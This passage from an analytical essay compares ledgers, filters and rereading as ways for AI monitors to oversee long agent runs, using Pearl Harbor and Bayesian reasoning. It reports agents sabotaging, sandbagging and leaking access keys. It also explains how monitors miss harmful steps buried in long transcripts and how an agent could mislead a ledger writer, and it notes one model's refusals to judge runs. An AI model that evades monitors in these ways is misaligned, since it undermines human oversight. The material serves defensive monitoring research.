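If the log contains each command with its arguments, a short program can list them without any model reading the run. The 12B reader got its best scores for single actions from such a list on both customer service collections. On τ-bench the program had an advantage because it could see tool calls that were missing from the models' text in half of the runs. On τ²-bench the program and the models both had the calls, and the program's list still scored slightly higher, at 0.994 against 0.979. It also took the least compute to read of any record. On SHADE-Arena, where the logs don't store arguments, the list scored only 0.802.

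The program did badly when a rule depended on more than one fact. On τ-bench's combined rules, the reader scored 0.496 with the program's list, no better than guessing. The list leaves out the user's messages, which may partly explain the score, although both rules are about what the agent did. The 12B model may also have been unable to count orders and add payments from a bare list of calls.

In the migration, a program could reliably record that the agent created an account at hour 11 and which permissions it gave the account, but not whether the task required the account, because that depends on what the user asked for.

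### What a ledger costs

Suppose that writing a ledger uses w tokens, checking it against one rule uses r, and checking the raw run uses R. For k rules, checked separately, the ledger costs w + kr tokens in total and rereading costs kR. The ledger is cheaper when

k > w / (R − r)

On SHADE-Arena, the writer read 29,966 tokens and wrote 1,894, on average, so w is 31,860. With r at about 2,100 and R at about 30,050,

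k > 31,860 / 27,950 ≈ 1.14

and the ledger pays for itself at the second rule. For eight rules it took 48,800 tokens, against 240,400 for rereading, or about a fifth. The break-even point was also two rules on τ-bench and was three on τ²-bench, where the runs were short and a ledger saved less on each check.

A ledger can't be cheaper for a single rule, because the model that writes it also has to read the whole run. The advantage also disappears if the company has all its rules ready and can check them in one call. In a separate test with ten rules about calendar tasks, rereading the runs with all the rules at once was about as accurate as using ledgers and cost about the same. Because written tokens usually cost more than read tokens, Nagarajan and colleagues also compared costs with written tokens counted four times. The break-even point stayed at two rules on SHADE-Arena but rose to three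 on τ-bench and five on τ²-bench.

The saving would be larger for the migration. If each of its 1,500 lines took 40 tokens, the ledger would be 60,000 tokens long. Writing it would use about 2.06 million tokens, and checking it against each of the ten indicators separately would bring the total to about 2.66 million, compared with 20 million for reading the run ten times. The ledger would also fit easily in a 200,000-token window, while the trajectory would not. The writer would have to work through the run in pieces, but that should matter less for a ledger than for a filter, because the writer can describe hour 11 correctly without knowing what happens at hour 43.

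No experiment in the paper tested this. Nagarajan and colleagues left out SHADE-Arena runs of more than 65,536 tokens, a limit about a thirtieth the length of the migration. Within that limit, the ledger reader's score on single-action rules fell slightly, from 0.896 on the shortest third of the runs to 0.850 on the longest third.

### What the ledgers left out

Ledgers did much worse on computer use, where agents work with files and commands. The reader had to detect sabotage in 159 such runs, using a written description of the possible attacks. It scored 0.770 with the narrative ledger and 0.896 by rereading. Most of the text in these runs was file contents and command output, which also contained the evidence. With the full action log the reader scored 0.865, but the log was nearly as long as the run.

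Nagarajan and colleagues examined 20 attacks that the model caught by rereading but missed with the structured ledger. In eight of them, the ledger didn't include the evidence. In six, it did, in one case explicitly, but the reader overlooked it. The other six were harder to classify. Improving both the ledger's writer and its reader would therefore have helped with more of these misses than improving only one.

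The ledgers also did badly on rules about the content of messages. The average score was 0.559 with the narrative ledger and 0.685 with rereading on two rules, one against sending a person's private information to anyone else and one against transactions or data sharing that the user hadn't requested. A ledger entry such as "emailed the clinic about the appointment" may be accurate but omit the medical details in the email. The instructions for the narrative ledger also didn't include recording what the user had requested, which is easy to fix.

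The third failure was that the narrative ledger often didn't record who had acted. In τ²-bench the customer can also change settings on the phone, and in roughly 237 of 300 runs the ledger included a customer's action without identifying whose it was. One rule forbade the agent to turn on roaming. In 14 innocent runs, the ledger recorded that roaming had been switched on or off but not that the customer had done it, and the reader wrongly flagged 12 of them. It flagged none of the other 247 innocent runs. Grabo's advice to include one's own side's actions would have helped only if the entries had also identified the side. For the same reason, a ledger for several agents working together would need the actor's name on every line.

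For a monitor that watches for misconduct, the most important limit may be the type of question. The ledger did best when the rule named a specific action. When the question was whether a SHADE-Arena run contained any of the described kinds of covert sabotage, the 12B model scored 0.560 with untrained structured ledgers, 0.662 with ledgers from trained writers and 0.680 by rereading, and the 31B model scored 0.751. It is much easier to use a ledger to answer "Did the agent open a connection to an unapproved address?" than "Is the agent preparing to steal something?" A company could break the second question into specific ones, much like an indicator list, and add more as it thinks of them.

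### Leaving out the verdict

The writer had to leave out judgements so that the reader couldn't copy a verdict made before the rule existed. This is a good reason if the company wants to reuse the ledger, but the experiments don't show that neutrality makes a ledger more accurate. Some of the trained writers included judgements despite the instructions, and when the researchers removed these from one writer's computer-use ledgers, the score fell slightly, from 0.788 to 0.764.

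An example in the paper still shows the risk. An agent preparing for a team meeting added a new email contact, and a trained writer recorded this with the note "Authorized: YES". The agent then sent that contact an email containing access keys. The writer marked the email as only partly authorised, but a reader checking the contact would have found it already marked as authorised in the ledger. A similar note beside the second service account at hour 11 would give every later reader a reason not to investigate it.

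The researchers also added short messages to some runs, meant to persuade a monitor that the harmful step was fine, and found no clear effect on detection with ledgers or rereading. They didn't test agents that try to make the ledger writer leave something out. Such an agent would only have to mislead the writer, because every later reader depends on what the writer recorded.

### Whether to keep the original

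Grabo was content to throw out most of the paper records once a good chronology existed. Nagarajan and colleagues instead want companies to keep the raw trajectories, and they want a person to read the original before any decision with serious consequences. In their view, finding no violation in a ledger doesn't prove that the agent complied.

The disagreement comes mostly from differences in the material being thrown away. Much of the paper Grabo dealt with consisted of situation reports that repeated information from two days earlier, and she still wanted analysts to have the important original items. A trajectory is often the only original record. In the check of 611 actions, even the narrative ledger omitted 135 of the recipients, amounts or file names. Deleting the runs would have permanently lost those details and saved the company almost nothing, because text is so cheap to store.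 The company would also still have had personal data to protect, because a ledger detailed enough to be useful contains names, addresses and account numbers, and needs the same access controls as the run it describes.

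## Whether relevance can be judged at the time

An oversight system that keeps a ledger can decide later which steps matter, but one that uses a filter has to decide as each step happens. People have argued for decades about whether anyone can reliably judge relevance at the time, mostly because of the Japanese attack on the American naval base at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, on 7 December 1941.

### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

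Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of military intelligence at the RAND Corporation, reconstructed in *Pearl Harbor* (1962) what American officials could have known before the attack, and when. American codebreakers were reading Japan's most secret diplomatic messages, and most of the time Washington correctly predicted Japan's diplomatic moves and military deployments. Wohlstetter wrote that the failure to anticipate the attack did not come from a lack of relevant material (quoted in her New York Sun obituary, *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94, Defense Analyst*).

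Wohlstetter called clues to the coming attack on Pearl Harbor signals, and the mass of other information around them noise. Much of the noise was good intelligence about something else. Japan really was about to advance into South-East Asia, and some of the evidence pointed to an attack on Siberia. Each signal also had a reasonable explanation unrelated to Hawaii.

| Date in 1941 | Signal | What Americans took it to mean | What was happening |
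|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September | Tokyo told its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report the ships in each | A way to shorten reports, a plan for sabotage, or Japanese thoroughness | The Japanese navy was planning the attack |
| Late November | Talks with Japan broke down, and naval task forces gathered in the South China Sea and Japan's island territories in the Pacific | Japan was about to strike south | Japan was about to strike south, and also at Hawaii |
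| 26 November | A listening station in the Philippines put the aircraft carriers near their bases in southern Japan | The carriers were at home | They had left a bay in the Kurile Islands, far to the north, that same day |
| From 27 November | The carriers sent no radio signals that Americans could pick up | The carriers were still at home | They were crossing the Pacific |

The request about Pearl Harbor looks damning now, but Tokyo was also asking about ships in other ports. Radio silence had an innocent explanation too, since ships in harbour can use telephone lines and need the radio less. Japan also broadcast false radio traffic, which American listeners accepted as real.

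On 27 November Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the US Navy, told his commanders in Hawaii and the Philippines to consider his message a "war warning". The text is in the National Archives' *Prologue to Pearl Harbor* (2018). Stark expected Japan to attack within days and named the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula and Borneo as possible targets. Somebody who used that message to decide what to keep would have saved every report of troop ships heading south, but would have had no particular reason to save a request about moorings in Honolulu.

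Wohlstetter's main point is that relevant signals are much easier to sort from irrelevant ones after the event. This is a serious problem for filtering by relevance, because an observation is relevant only to a particular suspicion. The mooring request, for example, was hardly relevant to a suspected invasion of Thailand. In his foreword to the book, Thomas Schelling blamed "a poverty of expectations", and people have since explained the surprise attacks on Israel in 1973 and 2023 in much the same way.

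### What twelve weak observations add up to

The case against filtering doesn't depend on Pearl Harbor, because simple arithmetic shows how much a filter can lose. Suppose that for every dishonest run there are 1,000 honest ones, so the prior odds of misconduct are 1 to 1,000. The monitor then makes an observation that occurs in 10% of dishonest runs and 5% of honest ones. Its likelihood ratio is 0.10 / 0.05 = 2, meaning that it is twice as probable if the agent is dishonest. To update the odds, the monitor multiplies them by the ratio:

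posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

One such observation changes the odds from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, which is hardly worth anyone's time. Twelve of them change the odds by a factor of 2¹² = 4,096:

(1 / 1,000) × 4,096 ≈ 4.1

The odds are now about 4 to 1 that the agent is dishonest, a probability of about 80%. But a filter that keeps only observations with a ratio above 5 drops all twelve, so a judge who relies on it still puts the odds at 1 to 1,000. The filter correctly rates each observation as weak, but it fails because it evaluates them one at a time.

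This calculation multiplies the ratios, which is correct only if the observations are independent, meaning that once we know whether the agent is honest, one of them tells us nothing more about the others. The steps of an agent often aren't independent. If the test system is slow, an honest agent may create an account for a faster one, reduce the logging and copy some data across, all for the same reason. Suppose the twelve observations come from three causes, and each cause is twice as probable in a dishonest run. If the observations add nothing beyond their causes, there are really only three pieces of evidence:

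(1 / 1,000) × 2³ = 8 / 1,000

The probability of misconduct is then under 1%. So whether a person should stop the agent depends on whether there are twelve causes or three. A monitor can determine this only if it has kept enough detail about each step to identify its cause.

Counting only the odd steps creates another problem. Suppose the monitor could have seen any of 100 kinds of odd step, each with the same 10% and 5% rates, and it saw twelve. The other 88 didn't happen, which is slightly reassuring. A missing step has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.95, or about 0.947, and 88 of those multiply to about 0.0086. All the evidence together gives

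4,096 × 0.0086 ≈ 35

and the odds are about 35 to 1,000, nowhere near 4 to 1. This makes sense, since an honest agent would take five such steps on average and a dishonest one ten. A filter that keeps anything slightly odd, and drops the rest, can therefore make a fairly ordinary run look alarming. The untrained safety memory that rejected every task may have had something like this problem.

So the arithmetic supports keeping weak evidence, but only with its context. In the migration, five independent steps with a likelihood ratio of 2 would raise the odds to 32 to 1,000, and accounting for the unusual things the agent could have done but didn't would lower them again.

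### Ten days of radio silence

Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, did this kind of calculation for Pearl Harbor. They imagined a US Navy analyst who hears nothing from the Japanese carriers after 26 November. Every twelve hours, she uses the silence to update her estimates of which large triangle of the Pacific the carriers are in and which of six targets they might attack.

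From documents of the time, Blum and Paté-Cornell estimated that Navy analysts should initially have put the chance that the carriers' next target was Oahu at 6.2%, and Manila Bay in the Philippines at 55.3%. After the talks broke down and new task forces were reported, these chances rose to 9.5% and 85.5%. An Army analysis from July 1941 that they used to list Japan's possible objectives hadn't mentioned Hawaii. But two American commanders in Hawaii had written that March that a fast Japanese raiding force might arrive without any warning from intelligence.

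They then estimated how likely the analyst was to hear nothing in any twelve-hour period, depending on where the carriers were and assuming that at least one of the two American listening stations was working.

| Where the carriers might be | Chance of radio silence |
|---|---|
| Japanese home waters | 0.8 |
| Open ocean, out of range of any target | 0.8 |
| Close to a target, including Oahu | 0.5 |
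| Near Japan's island territories or China | 0.2 |

Silence was four times as likely if the carriers were in home waters as if they were near the island territories, so it was evidence that they were not near the islands. But it was just as likely if they were in the open ocean, halfway to Hawaii, as if they were at home. When the Office of Naval Intelligence concluded on 1 December that the carriers were at home, it chose one of two explanations that fitted the silence equally well. A filter with a threshold of 5 would have discarded the silence even if someone had recorded it, because no ratio in the table is higher than 4.

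Even with perfect bookkeeping, the analyst wouldn't have predicted the attack. Her estimated chance of an attack on Oahu within seven days rose steadily, but by 6 December it was only about 2.5%. Blum and Paté-Cornell attribute this mainly to the low starting probability. Their method combines evidence consistently, but it can't reveal that the analyst's starting beliefs are wrong.

The model nevertheless produced an alert for Oahu on 2 December, because Blum and Paté-Cornell set the loss from a surprise attack on Oahu at 1 and the loss from an alert at 0.00001. If we ignore timing, these values make an alert worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above one in 100,000. The model did not produce the alert sooner only because an earlier alert would have brought no benefit and delay was worth something to the Navy. Blum and Paté-Cornell found no documents that gave these values, so they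 relied on their own sense of the history. They also found that the timing of the alert was sensitive to the loss they assigned to a missed attack.

A company couldn't use that threshold to raise alarms about its agents. With prior odds of 1 to 1,000, an alarm set at one in 100,000 would go off for every run before the agent had done anything. But the threshold for keeping a step can be far lower than the one for raising an alarm, because a line of text takes almost no space to store and a false alarm can stop two days of work. The Pearl Harbor model is therefore a better argument for keeping more steps than for raising more alarms.

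### When one running total is enough

If her question is fixed and the observations are independent, the analyst in the example with twelve observations doesn't need to remember any of them. She can keep only the current odds and multiply them by each new likelihood ratio. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic, because the original data add nothing to it for that question. The order of the observations doesn't matter either. Her base-2 log odds start at about −10 and rise by 1 with each observation, ending at about +2.

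This is the best case for a monitor with a tiny memory. A company that worries only about stolen customer data could have a model estimate one ratio for each of the migration's 1,500 calls, add the logarithms and discard the calls. If the ratios were right, the company would lose no evidence about theft. To track ten kinds of misconduct, it would need ten totals, which would still take up almost no storage.

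Keeping a single total stops working when the suspicion comes later. Suppose the monitor has kept one total for the question "Is the agent sabotaging the database?" At hour 11 the agent creates a second account. It is about as likely to do this whether or not it is a saboteur, so the total doesn't change. At hour 43, when the agent allows the new outside address, somebody starts to worry about theft. The account is now relevant, but no calculation can recover it from the total. Blum and Paté-Cornell accept a similar limit on their own model, which can give alerts only for crises that somebody has already imagined.

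A running total also fails if the monitor revises how much it trusts a source. In the Pearl Harbor model, each new report from a source can change how much the analyst trusts that source, and she then has to recalculate everything from the source's first report onward. Suppose the monitor discovers at hour 30 that the agent lied about why it copied the customer table. All of the agent's earlier explanations then deserve less weight, including the one for the second account. The monitor can make that correction only if it still has the explanations and knows which ratios depended on them.

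The same is true of shared causes. A monitor that learns at hour 20 that the test system was slow can regroup its observations if it has a list of them. If it has only a total of 4,096, it can't tell whether twelve causes produced that total or three causes counted four times each. Blum and Paté-Cornell treat dependent sources as one source for this reason. Some steps also matter only as a pair, as the new account and the outside connection might.

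A list of actions avoids all of these difficulties, and this seems to me the strongest theoretical argument for a ledger over a score.

### What a very small memory should ignore

An observer may not be able to keep even one exact number. Somebody following a situation informally might have only a few rough levels of concern, such as "fine", "a bit odd" and "worrying". Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, worked out how well such an observer can do. The observer has m memory states, and after each observation Xₙ moves to a new state that depends only on the old state and that observation:

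Tₙ = f(Tₙ₋₁, Xₙ)

The rule f can involve chance but never changes, and each state goes with a verdict. The observations are independent draws from one source, and they continue forever. Let γ be the highest likelihood ratio that any observation can have, divided by the lowest. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, Hellman and Cover's formula for the lowest long-run error rate simplifies to

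P* = 1 / (γ^((m−1)/2) + 1)

Suppose every observation has a ratio of either 2 or 1/2, so that γ = 4. The lowest error rate is then 33% with two memory states, 11% with four, and 0.8% with eight, which is only three bits of memory.

The formula depends on how strong the most extreme observations are, not on how often they occur. The survey *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* explains the kind of scheme that gets close to this limit.

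As this 2023 survey describes it, the observer moves up a state after an observation with a very high ratio, moves down after one with a very low ratio, and otherwise stays where it is. Ignoring weak evidence makes sense here because every move overwrites something the observer remembered. If an observer with two states has just seen strong evidence of guilt and then lets a weak sign of innocence change the verdict, it loses its record of the strong evidence.

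Wilson (2014), in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, reached a similar result for an observer who must act when the process ends, which has a fixed chance of happening after every signal. When that chance is very small, the best rule reacts only to the most informative signal in each direction. Wilson also showed that the best use of limited memory can produce confirmation bias and can make two observers disagree more after they see the same evidence. A monitor with too little memory might therefore appear to resist new evidence even if it uses the best available rule.

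These mathematical results support filtering only in narrow conditions. "Weak" here means weaker than the strongest evidence available. In the example with twelve observations, none has a ratio above 2, so Hellman and Cover's observer would use all of them, while a filter with a fixed threshold of 5 would use none.

The observer also needs plenty of time. If a decisive observation turns up once in 100,000 steps, an observer with unlimited time can wait for it, but a run of 1,500 calls has only about a 1.5% chance of containing one. Both results also assume a fixed pair of hypotheses, so they don't apply to a monitor that becomes suspicious of something new at hour 43. An agent might start honestly and change partway through, perhaps after reading a malicious web page. Monte and Said studied observers in such changing conditions and found cases in which having more than two memory states adds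 nothing.

Most importantly, AI monitors aren't this short of memory. A single 32-bit number has more than four billion possible values, and with γ = 4 an observer needs only eight states to get the long-run error below 1%. Hellman and Cover's near-optimal rules use randomization, but *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes* (Hellman, 1972) showed that a deterministic rule can make up for the lack of it with a fixed number of extra bits. Memory is therefore hardly a constraint when the question is known in advance. The theorems don't cover the harder case, where nobody has asked the question yet.

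### Whether quiet years have fewer signals

Wohlstetter chose her signals knowing which attack they pointed to, so her book can't show how many equally striking clues appeared in other years and were not followed by an attack. Scholars of intelligence nevertheless often assume that enough warning signs exist before every failure. The political scientist James Wirtz named this assumption the "First Law of Intelligence Failure".

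Kern, Gustafson and Hansen (2026), in *Leveraging data science to investigate intelligence failures*, tested this with US State Department cables from 1973 to 1979. They chose two events that surprised Washington in 1979, the fall of the Shah of Iran and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and compared the months before each with the quieter years of the mid-1970s. After removing duplicates and unreadable messages, they had about 14,200 cables on Afghanistan and 31,300 on Iran.

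They turned each cable into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning, so that cables on similar subjects get similar numbers. To find possible signals, they looked for cables unlike the others from the same 90 days, and counted a cable only if it stood out under at least three of nine combinations of settings. To find moments when analysts might have "connected the dots", they looked for sudden shifts in the average content or the variety of each month's cables.

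Outliers were no more common before the crises, and were slightly more frequent in the first half of the period. Some from the last years look prophetic, such as a 1978 report that Ayatollah Khomeini, the leader of the Iranian revolution, was getting weapons from Libya. But one strong outlier was about testing Afghan dried apricots. Others, from 1973 and 1976, concerned student protests in Iran that didn't threaten the Shah at the time, so an analyst would have been right to ignore them.

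The sudden shifts became more common towards 1979, more clearly for Afghanistan than for Iran, but Kern and colleagues thought these shifts were not exceptional compared with earlier fluctuations. They concluded that analysts had faced a steady flow of ambiguous information without a clear surge of warnings at the end.

The study has two cases and no statistical tests. Its measure of a signal is crude, because an unusual cable may be uninformative and an important one may use ordinary language. The program compared each cable with its neighbours, so it could also miss a general change, such as every cable becoming alarming in the same month. An archivist had already filtered the collection for relevance, removing the material that seemed unimportant before the researchers saw it.

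Still, the results are evidence against using a filter that keeps whatever looks unusual. In these files, it would have kept at least as much in the quiet years as before the disasters. The results also show a risk in keeping everything, because a complete archive of the same cables would have contained just as many false leads.

### What coding agents kept

A study of coding agents comes closer to the problem of an AI monitor. In *Trajectories That Segment Themselves*, Wei (2026) had agents state their current theory of a bug as they worked, and used these statements to divide each run into phases. Wei then compressed the runs with a fixed rule. Within each phase, the rule kept the theory, every command that changed something, every test with its result, and at most eight lines of search results. It reduced most of the remaining reading to a count.

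The search results are an interesting test because most are useless, but a few point to the file the agent will later change. The rule kept only 6% of these lines. In 67.7% of the 744 runs where the comparison made sense, the lines it kept named at least one file that the agent later edited. The same number of lines chosen at random did so in 56.0%.

The rule put files that the agent eventually edited at the top of its ranking, using information from later in the run that a live filter doesn't have. The gain of 11.7 percentage points was therefore made with hindsight, and it doesn't show that a filter can recognise relevance at the time. Even with hindsight, about a third of the runs lost every pointer to an edited file.

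The random result is surprisingly good for a method that discards 94% of the lines, probably because an agent tends to come across an important file in many searches, and keeping any one of those lines is enough. But the second account in the migration appears in one call at hour 11, or perhaps a handful, so a random 6% sample would probably miss it.

Choosing what to keep by type worked far better. The compressed records were 6.5% as long as the originals but kept 99.97% of the commands that edited files. Keeping the most recent part of each run, at the same length, saved 20.2% of them. This is expected, since the rule was to keep edits, but it shows that a short record can hold nearly every edit without anyone predicting which will matter. Wei didn't test whether an agent or a monitor could work well from these records.

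*What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026) compares keeping facts at random with choosing them in hindsight, in a setting where the agent could look up missing facts again. The two methods differed by an average of only 0.1 extra lookups, with a margin of error of about ±2.3. All the facts were about equally easy to retrieve, so it didn't much matter which ones the agent kept. This suggests that judging relevance well matters less when the archive is easy to search, at least for an agent that knows what it is missing, but a monitor may not know this.

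### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these studies makes someone choose what to keep during a run, seals the choice, and then checks whether what was kept is enough to answer a question that comes up later. Kern and colleagues suggest a similar test for human analysts. One group would secretly classify information as signals before the outcome was known, and a control group would judge the same information without doing so.

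For AI monitors, researchers could start with several hundred long runs that contain misconduct and at least as many honest ones with a similar number of odd steps. A selector would read each run in order and keep no more than, say, 5% of the text. It couldn't look ahead or go back for something it had dropped. *StateTape* (2026) imposes a similar restriction on a system that manages a coding agent's context. That system sees the current edit but gets no label showing what the task will need later.

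The same judge would then score four records of each run, all of the same length, without knowing how the researchers had made them.

| Record | What the selector knew |
|---|---|
| Chosen step by step | The run so far |
| Chosen at random | Nothing |
| Chosen by type, such as every command that changes something | A rule written before the run |
| Chosen with hindsight | The whole run and the question, but not whether the agent was honest |

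The hindsight selector mustn't know the verdict, because it could then give away the answer by picking only sinister steps from the bad runs. Its record shows how much a perfect sense of relevance could achieve at that length. If D is the share of bad runs that the judge catches while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones, the value of judging at the time is

V = (D_step − D_random) / (D_hindsight − D_random)

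V would be 1 if the live selector did as well as the one with hindsight, and 0 if it did no better than random selection. If the judge caught 40% of bad runs using records chosen at random, 80% using records chosen with hindsight and 70% using records chosen live, V would be 0.75. The researchers would need about 350 bad runs for each kind of record to reliably distinguish a catch rate of 60% from one of 70%, or probably fewer if they used the same runs throughout.

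The timing of the question matters most. In half the runs, the researchers would tell the selector beforehand what the judge will look for. In the other half, they would draw the question by lot after sealing the records. They should also vary the evidence, so that some runs contain one strong clue and others a dozen weak ones, with separate causes in some cases and shared causes in others. A selector that is given the question and needs to catch one strong clue should do well. If it also did nearly as well as selection in hindsight when there were a dozen weak clues and it wasn't given the question, the main objection to filtering would be wrong.

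## Whether a monitor does better with more in front of it

In principle, a longer record can't hurt a monitor. If a two-page summary of the billing migration is enough to show that the agent was dishonest, so are the full two million tokens, because everything in the summary came from them and the monitor can ignore the rest. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gives a formula for the best that any monitor can do with a given record:

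BA ≤ ½ + ½ · TV

BA is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad runs that the monitor flags and the share of good runs that it passes. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the records of good and bad runs differ. It ranges from 0, where the two kinds of record look alike and no monitor can do better than chance, to 1, where they never overlap and a perfect monitor would always be right. Shortening a record can lower TV but never raise it, so the best achievable BA is never higher with a summary than with the complete trajectory.

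Real monitors are less accurate than the information they are given would allow, and Xu calls this shortfall the oversight gap. Suppose the full record allows an accuracy of 90% and a summary allows only 75%. A monitor might still score 72% with the summary and 65% with the full record, so it would do better with less information. In practice, the important factor is how fast the gap grows as the record gets longer.

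### After 800,000 tokens of harmless work

In *Classifier Context Rot* (May 2026), Martin and Roger measured how transcript length affects monitors of coding agents. Earlier tests had rarely used transcripts of more than 100,000 tokens, though many real ones are far longer. Martin and Roger tested Anthropic's Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, using instructions similar to those Anthropic uses to check transcripts after a session ends. Each model was given a list of categories of harm, such as sabotage and weakening security, and had to answer true or false to whether the transcript contained any of them.

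They built long transcripts in two ways. In one test, they added a single plainly dangerous command, such as one that sends the user's data to an outside address, to the record of a real, harmless coding session. In the other, they used an existing test transcript in which an agent wrongly disables a firewall, which is harder to recognise, and put harmless sessions before it or on both sides of it.

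When the firewall transcripts came after 800,000 tokens of harmless work, the three models missed the dangerous action between 2 and 30 times as often as when they read the original transcripts alone. A larger ratio doesn't always mean more misses. A monitor whose miss rate rises 30-fold, from 1% to 30%, still misses fewer cases than one whose rate doubles from 30% to 60%. Martin and Roger also adjusted each model's instructions until it raised false alarms on under 2% of harmless transcripts, but they didn't measure that rate precisely, so one model may have been more cautious than another. Comparing a model with itself at different lengths is therefore safer than ranking the three.

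Position mattered too. With 500,000 tokens before the firewall transcript and 100,000 after it, a model that answered without reasoning caught only 5% of cases. Opus 4.6 also got worse, but did much better than that when it could reason at length before answering. The plainly dangerous commands were hardest to find in the middle of a transcript, again mostly for the model that didn't reason. More reasoning usually helped elsewhere, but not always. GPT-5.4 did no better with a bigger reasoning budget on the firewall transcripts with padding in front, and Opus 4.6 often didn't use the extra budget it had.

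The models did catch the plain commands when the transcript stopped right after them, so they could recognize such commands. Martin and Roger therefore tried inserting a reminder to the monitor to look for harmful actions after every tool call. This helped with the plain commands, but not with the firewall cases when they had 300,000 tokens of padding on both sides.

Repeated checks worked better. Here the monitor runs at many points during the session, each time on everything so far, so that at one of those points the harmful action is recent. The more often the monitor ran, the more it caught. This gets expensive, since a monitor that checks a run of 500,000 tokens every 50,000 tokens reads

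50,000 + 100,000 + … + 500,000 = 2,750,000 tokens

or 5.5 times as much as a single reading at the end. It also has ten chances to raise a false alarm where it had one before.

Training had limited benefits. Martin and Roger trained GPT-4.1 on transcripts with planted commands, and it got much better at finding similar commands but showed no statistically significant improvement on the firewall cases. They also tried training on a substitute task, checking made-up spending logs against a list of who needed approval. This helped a little with the planted commands but made the firewall results worse. They still think better training could reduce the problem.

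Martin and Roger's padding came from harmless sessions that had nothing to do with the firewall, so their design could measure only the effect of irrelevant text on a monitor. Surrounding text can also be relevant. In the billing migration, for example, a monitor would learn from the hours around the second service account whether the tests needed one. Martin and Roger also tested only harmful acts that take up a short stretch of the transcript, and they suspect that monitors would do even worse on acts spread over the whole run.

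The three companies have released stronger models since, and later studies don't settle whether the newer models share the weakness. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) found that long inputs led models to give premature, uncertain answers, but it tested four open models as search agents, not as monitors. Xu's paper came out in September 2026 but used nothing newer than GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. When Xu lengthened conversations from 2 turns to 64, two of seven monitors collapsed and the other five held up. Sixty-four turns is short for a coding agent, but the split suggests that a company should test its own monitor at the lengths it expects, because another model's result may not carry over.

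### When honest runs look worse

Long records can also make a monitor too suspicious. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, tested seven Claude models on a task in which an agent reads a user's email to find out what she owes her friends, then pays them. They lengthened the runs to more than 50,000 tokens by adding searches of emails and files. Each bad run had an honest twin without the violation, and the monitor scored every run from 1 to 5. To see how well it told them apart, they used the suspicion gap:

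Δ = average score of bad runs − average score of honest runs

In runs of more than 30,000 tokens, ordinary monitors gave honest runs higher scores than bad ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap had almost disappeared by 50,000 tokens. A company that used those scores to decide which agents to stop would have done about as well choosing at random.

Yang and colleagues attribute the effect to overload, and think that a monitor that loses track of events becomes suspicious by default. Padding may be a simpler explanation for part of the effect. An ordinary run of this task has 20,000 to 30,000 tokens, so much longer runs are mostly a product of padding. For two of the four kinds of violation, padding jumps from a tenth of the text or less to almost half just as the runs pass 30,000 tokens. An agent that is supposed to pay a few friends but spends half its time searching unrelated files looks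 odd, and a monitor might raise both twins' suspicion scores so close to the maximum that little gap could remain. Padding can't explain all of the effect, because the gap also collapsed in a third kind of violation, where the monitor had to add up several payments and padding never made up more than about a tenth of the text.

In their remedy, one model listed the relevant facts of the run in a ledger, and a second gave the score from this ledger alone. With the ledger, the gap stayed above 1.5 for most kinds of violation, even in the longest runs. All seven models improved at checking whether the agent had respected a restriction, such as paying only from one budget. The weakest model, Claude Haiku 3.5, improved little on the more complex kinds of violation.

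The two-stage monitor also had more specific instructions, though. Yang and colleagues wrote separate instructions for each kind of violation, telling the first model which facts to extract, while they asked the ordinary monitor only to look for concerning behaviour. The two-stage monitor therefore differed both in giving its judge less to read and in being told more precisely what to look for.

Xu's main experiment suggests that the second change matters a lot by itself. An assistant told a customer a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and the monitor had to decide whether it belonged to someone else. Sometimes the leaked value was the wrong kind for the field, such as a blood type, "O+", given as a delivery address. A 20-line program caught all of these, but nine language models caught only about 60% on average. When Xu told the models to check whether the value was the right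 kind for the field, the average rose from 59% to 84%. The conversations were short, so their length doesn't explain the misses.

In the harder version, the leaked value was as plausible as the right one, so no monitor could do better than chance from the conversation alone. Xu then gave the models the correct value from the company's own records, which is enough to tell the two apart, but they averaged only 68%. With the correct value and an explicit rule for comparing it, all six models in this part of the test scored 100%. The extra information helped, but most of the benefit depended on the monitor having a procedure for using it.

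Neutral lists also have a drawback. In the case with several payments, the second model sometimes gave low scores because the plain list of transfers did not indicate that the pattern was bad. But the neutral wording avoided a failure unrelated to length. Claude Haiku 4.5, used as an ordinary monitor, refused to judge between 80% and 100% of these runs, including all of the shortest ones, apparently because it mistook the request to judge a dubious payment for a request to help with one.

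### Reading in pieces

A simpler way to shorten what the monitor reads is to split the transcript into pieces. A small experiment from a 30-hour research sprint compared this with reading the whole transcript at once, using 553 transcripts that METR had collected, none longer than 150,000 tokens. In 293 of them the agent behaved normally. In the others it sandbagged, which means it deliberately did worse than it could, or showed related behaviour. The monitor was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that can take in a million tokens. It scored each transcript from 0 to 100, once as a whole and once in pieces of 20 messages, where the highest score for any piece became the final score.

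| What the agent did | Cases missed in the whole transcript that the pieces caught |
|---|---|
| Solved only part of a problem on purpose | About 93% |
| Imitated a weaker model | About 86% |
| Refused tasks | About 45% |
| Sabotaged tasks | A few more |
| Reasoned about aspects of the task that didn't matter | None |
| Gave up with resources left | None |

When the monitor read the transcripts in pieces, it also caught all but one of the cases it caught when reading them whole. All of these transcripts fit easily in the model's context window, and OpenAI had reported that the same model found a planted fact in a million tokens every time, wherever the fact was.

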